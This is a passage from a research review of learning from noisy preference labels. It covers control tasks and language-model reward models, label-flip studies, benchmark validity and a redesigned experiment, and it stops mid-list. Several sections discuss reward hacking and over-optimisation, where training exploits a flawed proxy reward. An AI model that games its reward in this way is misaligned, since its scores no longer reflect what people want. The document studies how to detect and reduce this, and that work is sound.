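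Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also selected their tasks, from benchmarks in which a hand-written reward leads agents to the wrong behavior. This is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the remedy may make results worse on tasks without that problem. On Push-Wall, an ordinary training task with no planted cue, Hwang and colleagues' reward models got 82% and 84% of comparisons right with reasons and 89% without. The researchers consider the differences on the training tasks too small to matter, and with three seeds they may be right.

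To estimate how often learned rewards fail, a researcher would have to fix a list of tasks before seeing any results, run the relearning test on all of them and report every outcome. *PrefO2O* does a small part of this. For each target task, the program draws three of the four remaining tasks at random to supply the preferences, so nobody can pick the sources that work best, but the researchers still chose the five tasks themselves.

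## Whether findings from control tasks hold for language models

Language models and control agents can both learn from choices between two pieces of behaviour, usually through the same Bradley–Terry formula. For a language model, the two pieces are answers to the same prompt. Training starts from a pretrained model that has usually also learned to imitate example answers. Developers then either fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model on its scores, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

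### Five differences and their likely effects

| | Control tasks | Text | Sensitivity to wrong labels should be | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random behaviour | A model that already gives usable answers | Lower in text | Partly measured |
| What the learned reward scores | Every step of a long sequence | One complete answer | Lower, unless training finds answers that the reward model overrates | Reasoning |
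| Limit on change | Usually none | A penalty for moving away from the starting model | Lower in text | Partly measured |
| Labels | Hundreds or thousands, mostly from a program, often collected during training | Often tens or hundreds of thousands, from people or other models, usually collected beforehand | Lower for random errors, higher for errors with a pattern | Partly measured |
| Standard for the final score | The built-in reward | Another model's judgement, or people's | Unclear, because this affects the measurement | Reasoning |

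A control agent that starts from random weights depends heavily on its first labels, because they shape the behaviour it collects for later comparisons. A pretrained model gives sensible answers before its first comparison, so it can be expected to depend less on those labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, compared three Llama models trained on labels with increasing flip rates. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy best, followed by the base version of the same model and then a 3-billion-parameter model. This ranking matched how far apart each model's internal representations placed the two kinds of example. None of the three started from random weights, so the experiment supports the expectation without testing it directly.

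A language model that starts out good can get worse when trained on human feedback. The fair baseline for a text experiment is therefore the model before that training, much as a trivial reward is the fair baseline for a control task.

The second row of the table is based only on reasoning. A control agent's bad action can lead to states that the reward model was not trained on, where the next score may be wrong too. A language model's single answer leads to no later states, but there are so many possible answers that the reward model was trained on hardly any of them. Strong optimisation may find some that the reward model scores too highly.

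The penalty works against this. Training maximises the average of

r̂ − κ · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r̂/κ) and rescales. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the answer gains an unearned factor of 7.4 at κ = 0.5 but only 1.6 at κ = 2. The same limit applies to answers that deserve their scores, so a strong penalty also restricts what correct labels can teach.

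Text datasets often contain an unknown number of errors before researchers add noise. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogue comparisons from Anthropic, are wrong. If 25% are wrong, randomly reversing 20% of all the labels raises the error rate to 35%, though a chart would show "20% noise".

### One method on robots and on text

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, tested one idea in both settings. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own allowance δ for being wrong. If g is the learned score of the preferred option minus that of the other, the loss is

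−ln σ(g + δ) + λδ

where σ turns a gap into a probability and λ sets the price of an allowance. The best allowance is whichever is larger, ln(1/λ − 1) − g or zero. The effect is to cap the pull of any single label at λ. Suppose the reward model gives segment A a probability of 0.73, as in the worked example of the Bradley–Terry loss, and λ is 0.4. A label for A needs no allowance and pulls with the usual strength of 0.27. A label for B gets an allowance of 1.4 and pulls with a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.73.

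The control experiments used three simulated bodies, ten training runs per condition and three kinds of teacher error. The stochastic and myopic teachers work as in *B-Pref*. The stochastic teacher makes more errors at higher temperatures, and the myopic teacher has a stronger bias at lower discount factors. The "irrational" teacher reverses the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. Its mildest setting reverses 6.25% of labels, and by the same formula its harshest reverses 25%. Each cell gives the normalised return with the ordinary loss, then with R3M.

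| Errors | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, temperature 1 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.69 |
| Stochastic, temperature 3 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.65 |
| Myopic, discount 0.7 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.16, 0.38 |
| Myopic, discount 0.3 | 0.69, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| Irrational, 6.25% of labels | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Irrational, 25% of labels | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.08, 0.16 |

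With the middle settings included, R3M had the higher average in 26 of 27 conditions and raised the mean return from 0.59 to 0.67. It helped little with the harshest errors, where nearly all the clearest pairs were mislabeled. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. On Hopper, the stronger myopic bias apparently did less harm than the weaker one, and separate runs varied by around 0.4. Bukharin and colleagues also tuned each method by its true return, which real users of feedback cannot do.

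For text, R3M adds the same allowance for labelling errors to DPO. The researchers used it to train Llama-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions from Anthropic's dialogue data. They chose these datasets because people had labelled them and had probably made mistakes, so the main text results involve errors already in the data. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the starting model. R3M beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogue comparisons and plain DPO in 59.9%. For summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a lead of four points is suggestive but not decisive. The published scores also imply that R3M gained its extra wins from ties, since it lost about as often as plain DPO on dialogue (11.5% against 11.2%) and slightly more often on summaries (11.1%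 against 9.0%).

R3M gave an allowance to 1.2% of the dialogue labels, far below the estimates of 25% or more for the same family of data. The two figures measure different things, because the share with allowances depends on λ and on which labels have low probability under the model. Claude agreed less often with the labels that received allowances, which supports the idea that more of them were wrong.

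Bukharin and colleagues then reversed 10% and 20% of the text labels at random. R3M still outperformed DPO, and its lead on summaries grew.

R3M therefore had an advantage in both settings, but the size of that advantage cannot be compared between them. Normalised return and win rate have different scales, and the two sets of experiments used different types of error, with random reversals only in text and the other three types only in control. The control experiments compared R3M only with the ordinary loss, while the text experiments also included a simple filter that discarded uncertain pairs. The filter did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on dialogue (55.1%), a change in rank that resembles those between control tasks.

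The theory also does not fully match the tests. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn a reward as accurately as if every label were right, but only when the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. This guarantee does not cover a constant error rate of 10%.

### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built a simulated teacher for text, and many later experiments copy the design:

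1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which other researchers had fitted to human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" reward model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
3. They fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
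4. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the program generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which they call over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

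best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the amount of data. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gold score falls to 0.66.

Every label in this experiment agreed with the gold model, so the decline does not come from wrong labels. Similarly, Tien and colleagues trained reward models on error-free comparisons, and the control agents trained with them learned the wrong behaviour. Gao and colleagues also analyse the case where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimisation then selects partly for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy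 score, but it never falls. The observed fall must therefore come from noise with another distribution or from errors of another kind.

The number of labels also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, though Gao and colleagues report that other internal results contradict part of this finding. By the rule for random reversals, it would take about 8,000 labels with a 25% flip rate to match 2,000 correct ones. A text experiment with only 500 comparisons, the number Páez Franco used on Pendulum, might have shown no learning at any error rate.

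A gold model makes text experiments cheap and repeatable, but it rests on strong assumptions:

- Its preferences are consistent, whereas annotators disagree with one another.
- It is itself a network fitted to limited human data, so its mistakes become part of the truth.
- In Gao and colleagues' study, the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, which may make its judgements easier to learn than people's.
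- Optimisation may produce answers unlike any that the gold model learned from, where its own scores are least trustworthy.

A control task's built-in reward may be a poor description of what people want, but it doesn't become less accurate when the agent does something new.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how labels and optimisation limit each other. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

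√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. The formula fitted well with error-free labels and with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry teacher.

Because of the logarithm in the formula, large text experiments may be able to lose many labels and still keep most of the gain. If randomly reversing 25% of 300,000 labels makes them only as useful as 75,000 correct ones, the formula predicts a loss of about 6% of the gain. If only one comparison in a thousand is relevant to any given prompt, the predicted loss is 13%. If K is the smaller of the two terms, losing labels does not reduce the gain. This calculation gives a reason to expect tolerance but does not measure it, because it combines two approximate rules and Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels were not uniform reversals.

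Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied errors that arise in the proxy itself. Their experiments used Reddit summaries, a standard task in this research, and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. They took the labels and the final scores from a gold model and did not flip any labels.

Their method, SignCert-PO, starts from the fact that training raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If the proxy puts an answer on the wrong side of the average, training pushes it the wrong way. For each answer, the program calculates how far the proxy's last layer would have to change to move the answer across:

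distance to a change of sign = |score − group average| / ‖features − average features‖

It multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − t/distance, where t is a threshold. With t = 0.1, an answer at a distance of 0.25 keeps 60% of its influence. An answer at a distance of 0.05 has its influence multiplied by −1, which reverses its effect on training.

The table gives win rates against human-written reference answers, as judged by the gold model. "Best rival" is the most successful of three other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

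| Task and model | Starting model | Ordinary training | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
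| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both models worse than they started. On summaries it improved every model, by 5 to 54 percentage points, so whether over-optimisation looks serious depends on the choice of text task. The ranking of methods also changed. SignCert-PO came first in five rows of results, but on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B it scored 12 points below a rival method.

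The results also qualify the expected benefit of the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a very weak penalty (κ = 0.001), the gold score collapsed under both ordinary training and SignCert-PO. Stronger penalties worked better when combined with SignCert-PO. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty only stopped training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Like Bukharin and colleagues, Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the final measure, which in their case was the gold model's win rate.

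### Errors added to text data

The text studies that flip labels give clearer evidence about sensitivity, and they repeat the contrast between random and patterned errors from control.

Im and Li studied the effect of randomly flipping labels. They used Anthropic's evaluation datasets, in which each statement either fits a given trait or doesn't, and picked two traits that the model separates to different degrees. They avoided HH-RLHF because its existing label errors would have hidden the effect of the first few flips. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses, and averaged the results of ten runs.

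Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high up to a larger flip rate for the well-separated trait ("willingness to make acausal trades") than for the other ("desire to remove safety precautions"). Their theory explains why. When the groups overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as

1 / [γ²(1 − 2ε)²]

where γ measures how tightly each group clusters. The factor (1 − 2ε)² is the one that governs random reversals in control. This part of the arithmetic therefore seems to hold in both settings, with the clustering of the data as an additional influence. Separation is also the kind of measurable property that Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to use when they justify an environment. The limitation is that Im and Li measured how well the models ranked pairs, and did not judge any answers the models wrote.

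Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the chance that a label was flipped depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. They used UltraFeedback, whose scores come from AI models, and removed pairs with nearly equal scores to clean the data before adding errors. They also used HH_Golden, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ much more clearly. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair and corrects the loss accordingly. If the estimated rate is above 50%, the method can treat the label as its opposite.

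The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Each cell gives accuracy on new comparisons, then the win rate against the model before preference training, counting each tie as half a win.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68%, 67% | 73%, 67% | 99%, 87% | 100%, 89% |
| 10% | 62%, 60% | 67%, 68% | 94%, 34% | 99%, 89% |
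| 20% | 59%, 56% | 70%, 67% | 84%, 30% | 98%, 83% |
| 30% | 55%, 65% | 71%, 70% | 73%, 21% | 99%, 88% |
| 40% | 52%, 64% | 71%, 70% | 59%, 27% | 99%, 79% |

Xu and colleagues observe that accuracy fell more sharply on HH_Golden and attribute this to its larger gap between preferred and rejected answers. That seems to contradict Im and Li, who found that well-separated data tolerate more errors. But HH_Golden also started much further above chance. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO lost 31% of its lead over guessing on HH_Golden and 53% on UltraFeedback, which agrees with Im and Li. (The comparison is rough, because the UltraFeedback run without flips used the full dataset and the others used the filtered one.)

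The effect of flipped labels on win rate depended on the dataset. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the model's win rate from 87% to 34%, so it wrote worse answers than before training. On UltraFeedback, the win rate with 40% flipped was almost the same as with none. An experimenter who used only one of these datasets could have concluded that DPO is fragile or that it tolerates heavy label noise, depending on which they chose.

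Flipping labels barely affected FA-DPO, but Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a logistic formula over features of the pair, the same kind of formula FA-DPO uses to estimate flip rates. They restricted FA-DPO to features based on length so that the match would not be perfect, but human errors may not follow a logistic formula at all. The accuracy figures are averages over five random samples of test pairs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

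Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, labelled single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, because product users leave clicks and likes more readily than they compare two answers. They converted the ratings in three public datasets (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF) into such labels and treated the results as correct. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and added errors to the rest with a probability that varied from answer to answer. CleanRM uses the clean labels to estimate these probabilities and then corrects the loss.

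Pan and colleagues measured the reward models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained directly on the corrupted labels scored −0.19, and CleanRM scored 0.34. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful answers, the first model scored 0.65 and CleanRM scored 0.80. When they replaced the individual error rates with a single rate for all answers, CleanRM's HelpSteer score fell to 0.10. As in the control experiments with RIME, a correction designed for uniform errors works poorly when errors depend on content. The main comparison includes no reward model trained on clean labels alone, so it shows which method did best but not how much of the accuracy lost to corrupted labels that method recovered.

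### Whether reward-model scores predict the trained model

Training a language model is expensive, so researchers often stop after fitting the reward model and report its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled pairs. Noise studies could do the same if that accuracy predicted the quality of the trained language model.

The evidence is mixed. In experiments with simulated preferences, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark scores are a good guide to performance in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because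 the result also depends on the training set-up. It advises developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of simply using the model.

One cause, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that a benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes. Ono and colleagues found that under ordinary training, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers dropped towards 50% as the language model moved away from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling chooses among the starting model's answers, which may be why benchmarks predict its results better than those of training.

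Pan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained two language models with each of six reward models, which differed in how they handled wrong labels, and ran three safety tests on the results. For all six combinations of language model and test, the order of the safety scores matched the order of the reward models' R² on PKU-SafeRLHF. The combinations are not independent, since they share the same six approaches to wrong labels. Still, a reward model's accuracy may be a fair guide to the trained model's performance when the reward models differ in only one respect and the final test resembles the training data. Otherwise it can fail badly, as it did on HH_Golden, where the DPO model ranked 94% of new pairs correctly but wrote worse answers than the model it started from.

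Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took the most direct approach. They calculated 12 measures of reward-model quality across 12 domains, then ran the full training and asked people on a crowdsourcing platform to compare the resulting language models. A benchmark chosen this way has at least been checked against people's judgments of the trained models. The other results suggest repeating the check when the training method changes.

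### From single answers to long tasks

The text experiments on wrong labels and over-optimisation all relied on judgements of single answers. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to get worse with long-running agents, language models that carry out many steps on their own, though they did not test any. There are good reasons to agree. Each action such an agent takes changes what it encounters next, as with a walking robot, so an error in the learned reward can lead the agent into situations that no label covers. Someone comparing two long records of work may also overlook an early mistake, much as the myopic teacher does.

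Results from single-answer experiments, like those from Pendulum, may not hold in longer tasks. If a method tolerates 20% wrong labels in summarization, researchers still need to test whether it tolerates the same share in a longer task with the same number of labels.

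## How to choose environments and justify the choice

Hardly anyone tests tolerance of wrong labels in the task where people will eventually use a method. A result from a stand-in is useful only if the stand-in resembles that task in the respect that matters, and a reader should be able to check the resemblance. Five steps make this possible:

1. State the claim and the tasks it should cover. "The method is robust" is too vague to test. "In simulated walking tasks with about 500 comparisons, reversing 25% of them at random costs the agent less than a fifth of what it learned" could turn out to be false.
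2. Name the property of a task on which the claim depends. For random reversals, an obvious candidate is the number of spare labels, because a task with more comparisons than it needs can hide the harm.
3. Measure that property in the chosen environments. For spare labels, the experimenter can halve the number of error-free comparisons and see how far the agent's return falls.
4. Include a case in which the method should fail. A filter that discards surprising labels should fail when the errors fall on pairs that the reward model barely separates. If it succeeds there, either the explanation of how it works is wrong or an agent can solve the task without the labels.
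5. Limit the conclusion to what the experiment varied. Two simulated bodies, one learning algorithm and random reversals support a conclusion about exactly those.

The experimenter should take the first four steps before any results come in. Someone who chooses the environments afterwards can drop the ones that went badly, and readers would not know. Naming the property is the hardest step because it requires some idea of why the method works. Without one, the experimenter can still run the study but should present it as exploration, not a test of robustness.

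### What the usual reasons can support

Papers often give only a short reason for their choice, such as that other researchers used the same environment. Precedent allows comparison with earlier results if the version, the teacher and the number of labels match, but it does not show that the environment suits the new question. CartPole, which *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) traces to a 1983 paper, began as a test of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ending an episode when the pole falls does no harm in that setting, but it reveals the goal to an agent that is supposed to learn it from labels.

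Researchers who test language models have the same habit. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12% took their questions only from easily available sources, and another 27% took some of them from such sources. One example is a benchmark built from a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the benchmark cannot predict how well a model will handle larger ones.

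Needing little compute is a good reason to choose an environment if the experimenter uses the compute saved. Such a task makes it possible to run many seeds, flip rates and label budgets, and some questions can't be answered without all of these. Páez Franco's Pendulum agents trained for a twentieth as many steps as the walking agents, but both tasks had three runs per condition, so the shorter training did little to make the Pendulum results more precise.

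Simple environments make faults easier to diagnose, as Freire and colleagues showed with their small tasks, and one failure in such a task is enough to disprove a claim that a method always works. A success is much weaker evidence, since a small task can also hide a fault. McKinney and colleagues, for instance, found damage from longer training in Half-Cheetah but not in their 10-by-10 grid.

Experimenters who justify a task as realistic often mean only that it looks like the real one, which psychologists call face validity. That is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of tasks, but the experimenter still has to show that the task resembles the real one in the property the claim is about.

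### From a purpose to a number

Voelcker and colleagues propose four terms for describing what an environment is for. The right-hand column applies them to wrong labels.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The overall aim of the field | Agents that do what people want when nobody can write the reward |
| Problem | A concrete obstacle to that aim | Labels cost money and some are wrong |
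| Property | A feature of environments that bears on the problem | How many labels a task has to spare |
| Measurable quantity | A number that stands for the property | The return lost when the number of error-free comparisons is halved |

These terms make it easy to see a gap between them. "Legged robot" is loosely a property, but it has no number and no stated connection to wrong labels. Voelcker and colleagues also want any such number to be computable in arbitrary benchmarks, so that researchers can compare benchmarks. The example in the table can be computed only where a true reward exists, which excludes most text tasks.

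Psychologists have worked on a similar difficulty for decades, because nobody can measure personality directly either. Their term is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing that the test's designers wanted to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes its definition from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and argues that benchmarks without evidence of validity oversell what they show. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence, which carry over to feedback experiments fairly directly:

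- Content validity asks whether a test covers the whole of its subject or only the part that is easy to measure. Random reversals are easy to generate, but people also tire and misunderstand the task.
- Criterion validity asks whether the score agrees with an outside standard. For simulated labels, the natural standard is the result with people's labels.
- Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same thing. The two hopping robots failed this check, since they ranked the same algorithms differently.
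- Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with tests of something else.

Robustness experiments can easily fail the discriminant check. Suppose method X gets a return of 800 when all labels are correct and 700 when 20% are wrong, while method Y gets 600 and 580. Ranking the methods by their return with wrong labels puts X first, although X lost five times as much as Y. That ranking mostly reflects how well each method learns in general.

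In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of confusion in 56 language-model benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

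The last result is a reason not to take all control tasks from one suite. Such tasks can agree because they share a reward scale and a rule for ending episodes. Desai and colleagues point out that two tests can disagree on how to rank models because they define a concept in different but reasonable ways. A low correlation therefore shows that the tests are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which one is at fault.

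Few researchers do much of this. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53% of the papers gave some evidence of validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that includes giving a rationale connecting the definition, the task and the metric. They suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item skipped. Researchers running a feedback experiment could do the same with the five steps above in about a page.

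### The effective horizon and bsuite

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define the effective horizon, Voelcker and colleagues' example of a measurable quantity, through a simple planning algorithm:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
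3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the next state.

With A possible actions and T steps in an episode, each of the T decisions needs Aᵏ·m episodes of T steps. The total is T²·Aᵏ·m steps, which equals T² multiplied by A to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon H is the smallest value that this exponent can take:

H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of random trials that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Suppose a task has four actions and 100 steps, and looking one action ahead with 64 random trials is enough. If no other k gives a lower H, then H is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4, and the algorithm needs 100² × 4⁴, or about 2.6 million, steps. Trying every sequence of 100 actions would take about 10⁶⁰ episodes.

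H is about as large as T when only one sequence of actions in the whole episode earns any points, and small when every correct action earns a point. H stays small even if the environment gives all the points at the end, because random play from a better position still finishes with more points.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated bounds on H for 155 tasks from Atari, another set of video games called Procgen, and MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In 104 of the tasks, an agent plays optimally if it always chooses the action that would do best if followed by random play. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Where PPO succeeded, the predictions based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps it needed. For DQN, another standard algorithm, the correlation was 0.74. The numbers of steps the two algorithms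 needed correlated with each other at 0.77, so H predicts how many steps each algorithm needs about as well as the other algorithm's results do.

This is good evidence that H measures something real about exploration. But H can't yet be used for Pendulum or a walking robot, because it assumes a finite list of actions and an environment without chance events, and computing it requires a full table of states. It also describes a task in which the agent sees the true reward. A task can be easy to explore and still need many labels, or the reverse. Páez Franco suggested measuring the complexity of environments as future work, and H would cover only the exploration part.

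Osband and colleagues at DeepMind built bsuite, a collection of small experiments that are each designed to test one ability. They want an experiment to be simple and fast, to push agents beyond their normal range, and to show how performance changes with difficulty.

In one of these experiments, the agent sees a single binary signal at the start and must act on it N steps later, with N between 1 and 100. An agent with a memory did well up to N = 30 and no better than chance beyond that, as theory predicts, because its training passed information back over exactly 30 steps. In another, Deep Sea, the agent must move right at every one of N steps. An agent acting at random succeeds once in 2ᴺ episodes, which is about once in a thousand at N = 10 and once in 10¹⁵ at N = 50.

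The bsuite experiments most similar to tests with wrong labels repeat the benchmark's basic tasks, including CartPole, with five levels of random noise added to the reward. Because the agent sees this noisy reward at every step, the results provide little evidence about how reversed comparisons affect learning. Osband and colleagues also state that bsuite does not replace large, difficult challenges.

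Experimenters who study labels could still use adjustable difficulty. Freire and colleagues' Branching task requires ten correct choices in a row, but a researcher could also run versions that require two, four, six and eight, testing the same flip rates in each. Weakening Pendulum's motor would have a similar effect, because the agent would need more swings to get upright. If tolerance of flipped labels fell as the motor got weaker, that result would have far fewer possible explanations than a difference between Pendulum and a walking robot.

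### A loss measured against a trivial reward

Comparing the harm across tasks requires a common scale. Normalised return has no fixed zero point, but a trivial reward can supply one. If J(0) is the true return after training on error-free labels, J(ε) the return with a flip rate of ε, and J(trivial) the return after training on a reward that carries no information, then

adjusted loss = [J(0) − J(ε)] / [J(0) − J(trivial)]

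A loss of 0% means the errors did no harm, and a loss of 100% means training with the labels worked no better than training without them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Easy task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free labels, J(0) | 490 | 900 |
| Labels with errors, J(ε) | 480 | 700 |
| Trivial reward, J(trivial) | 470 | 50 |
| Raw loss | 10/490 = 2% | 200/900 = 22% |
| Adjusted loss | 10/20 = 50% | 200/850 = 24% |

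As a share of what the labels added, the loss from label errors is larger in the easy task. The labels added only 20 points there, and the errors removed half of that gain. Raw loss makes the method look much more tolerant of errors in the easy task because it ignores how little the labels added.

The formula has precedents. Shin and colleagues used a similar ratio, with the true reward in place of error-free labels, to decide which tasks needed a reward at all. Several bsuite scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour.

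The adjusted loss also works when returns are negative, as they always are in Pendulum. If every episode has T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cT to all three returns and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Adding 1,000 to the harder task's returns would cut its raw loss from 22% to 11% without changing the adjusted loss.

The measure is unreliable when its denominator, J(0) − J(trivial), is small. If each average in the table had a standard error of 5, the standard error of the adjusted loss would be about 31 percentage points in the easy task and less than one in the harder task. The easy task's 50% could then easily be 20% or 80%, so that task could not measure tolerance with this many runs. An experimenter should check that the denominator is large compared with its own uncertainty before interpreting the ratio.

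The choice of trivial reward also matters, because a zero reward, a constant reward and an untrained reward network can lead to different behaviour. The experimenter should list the candidates in advance and use the one with the highest return. If anything, this makes the loss larger, so a claim of robustness is more cautious. The experimenter should also report the raw returns alongside the ratio, because a user may not care about a loss of ten points even if it is half of what the labels contributed.

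### Redesigning a small study

Páez Franco found that 25% reversals did no clear harm in Pendulum under active selection but did harm in Bipedal Walker. A redesigned study could test that contrast directly on the same hardware. It would leave out Lunar Lander, random selection and the flip rates of 50% and above, and use the time for this set of runs:

| What the agent trains on | Runs per task | What the runs are for |
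|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 8 | Shows that the algorithm can learn the task |
| A zero reward | 8 | Candidate for J(trivial) |
| An untrained reward network, new for each run | 8 | Candidate for J(trivial) |
| 500 comparisons with 0%, 25% or 40% reversed | 24 | Gives the loss at Pendulum's original number of labels (Bipedal Walker had 700) |
| 2,000 comparisons with 0%, 25% or 40% reversed | 24 | Shows whether more labels make up for errors |

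Experimenters should do the runs without labels first. If an agent trained with zero reward does nearly as well as one trained with the true reward, they can replace the task before collecting any comparisons.

The two label budgets then test whether the task has more labels than it needs, which is the property the claim depends on. It does if 500 and 2,000 error-free comparisons lead to the same return. By the rule for random reversals, 2,000 comparisons with 25% reversed should be as informative as 500 correct ones and so give a similar return. With 40% reversed, 500 comparisons are only as informative as about 20 correct ones, so the method should fail. If the Pendulum agent succeeds anyway, the task needs hardly any labels, which would explain its tolerance of wrong labels better than low complexity does.

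The new study should also use an error-free teacher in both tasks, with the same segment length and no discount, because Páez Franco's simulated teacher was less reliable in the walking task even before the reversals. The Pendulum agents should train for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, because the original agents never came close to balancing the pendulum. The experimenter can tune each task with error-free labels and a fixed number of trials, then freeze the settings.

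The study has 144 runs, compared with 108 in the original, but much of the original's computing went into evaluation. According to the thesis's appendix, the program tested each agent for ten episodes after every 10,000 training steps. At 3,500 steps an episode, that is 35,000 test steps for every 10,000 training steps. With these settings, the original simulated about 610 million steps, of which 390 million were tests. The new study would simulate about 310 million if it tested each agent only once, for 20 episodes at the end. However, it would have 37% more training steps, which are slower than test steps. The original took 18 to 22 days of computing, so the new study would probably take between 9 and 30 days.

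To test the difference between the tasks, the experimenter should treat each run as one observation and compare the adjusted losses:

1. For every condition, draw eight runs at random from its eight, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the adjusted loss in each task from the averages of these runs, and subtract Pendulum's from the walker's.
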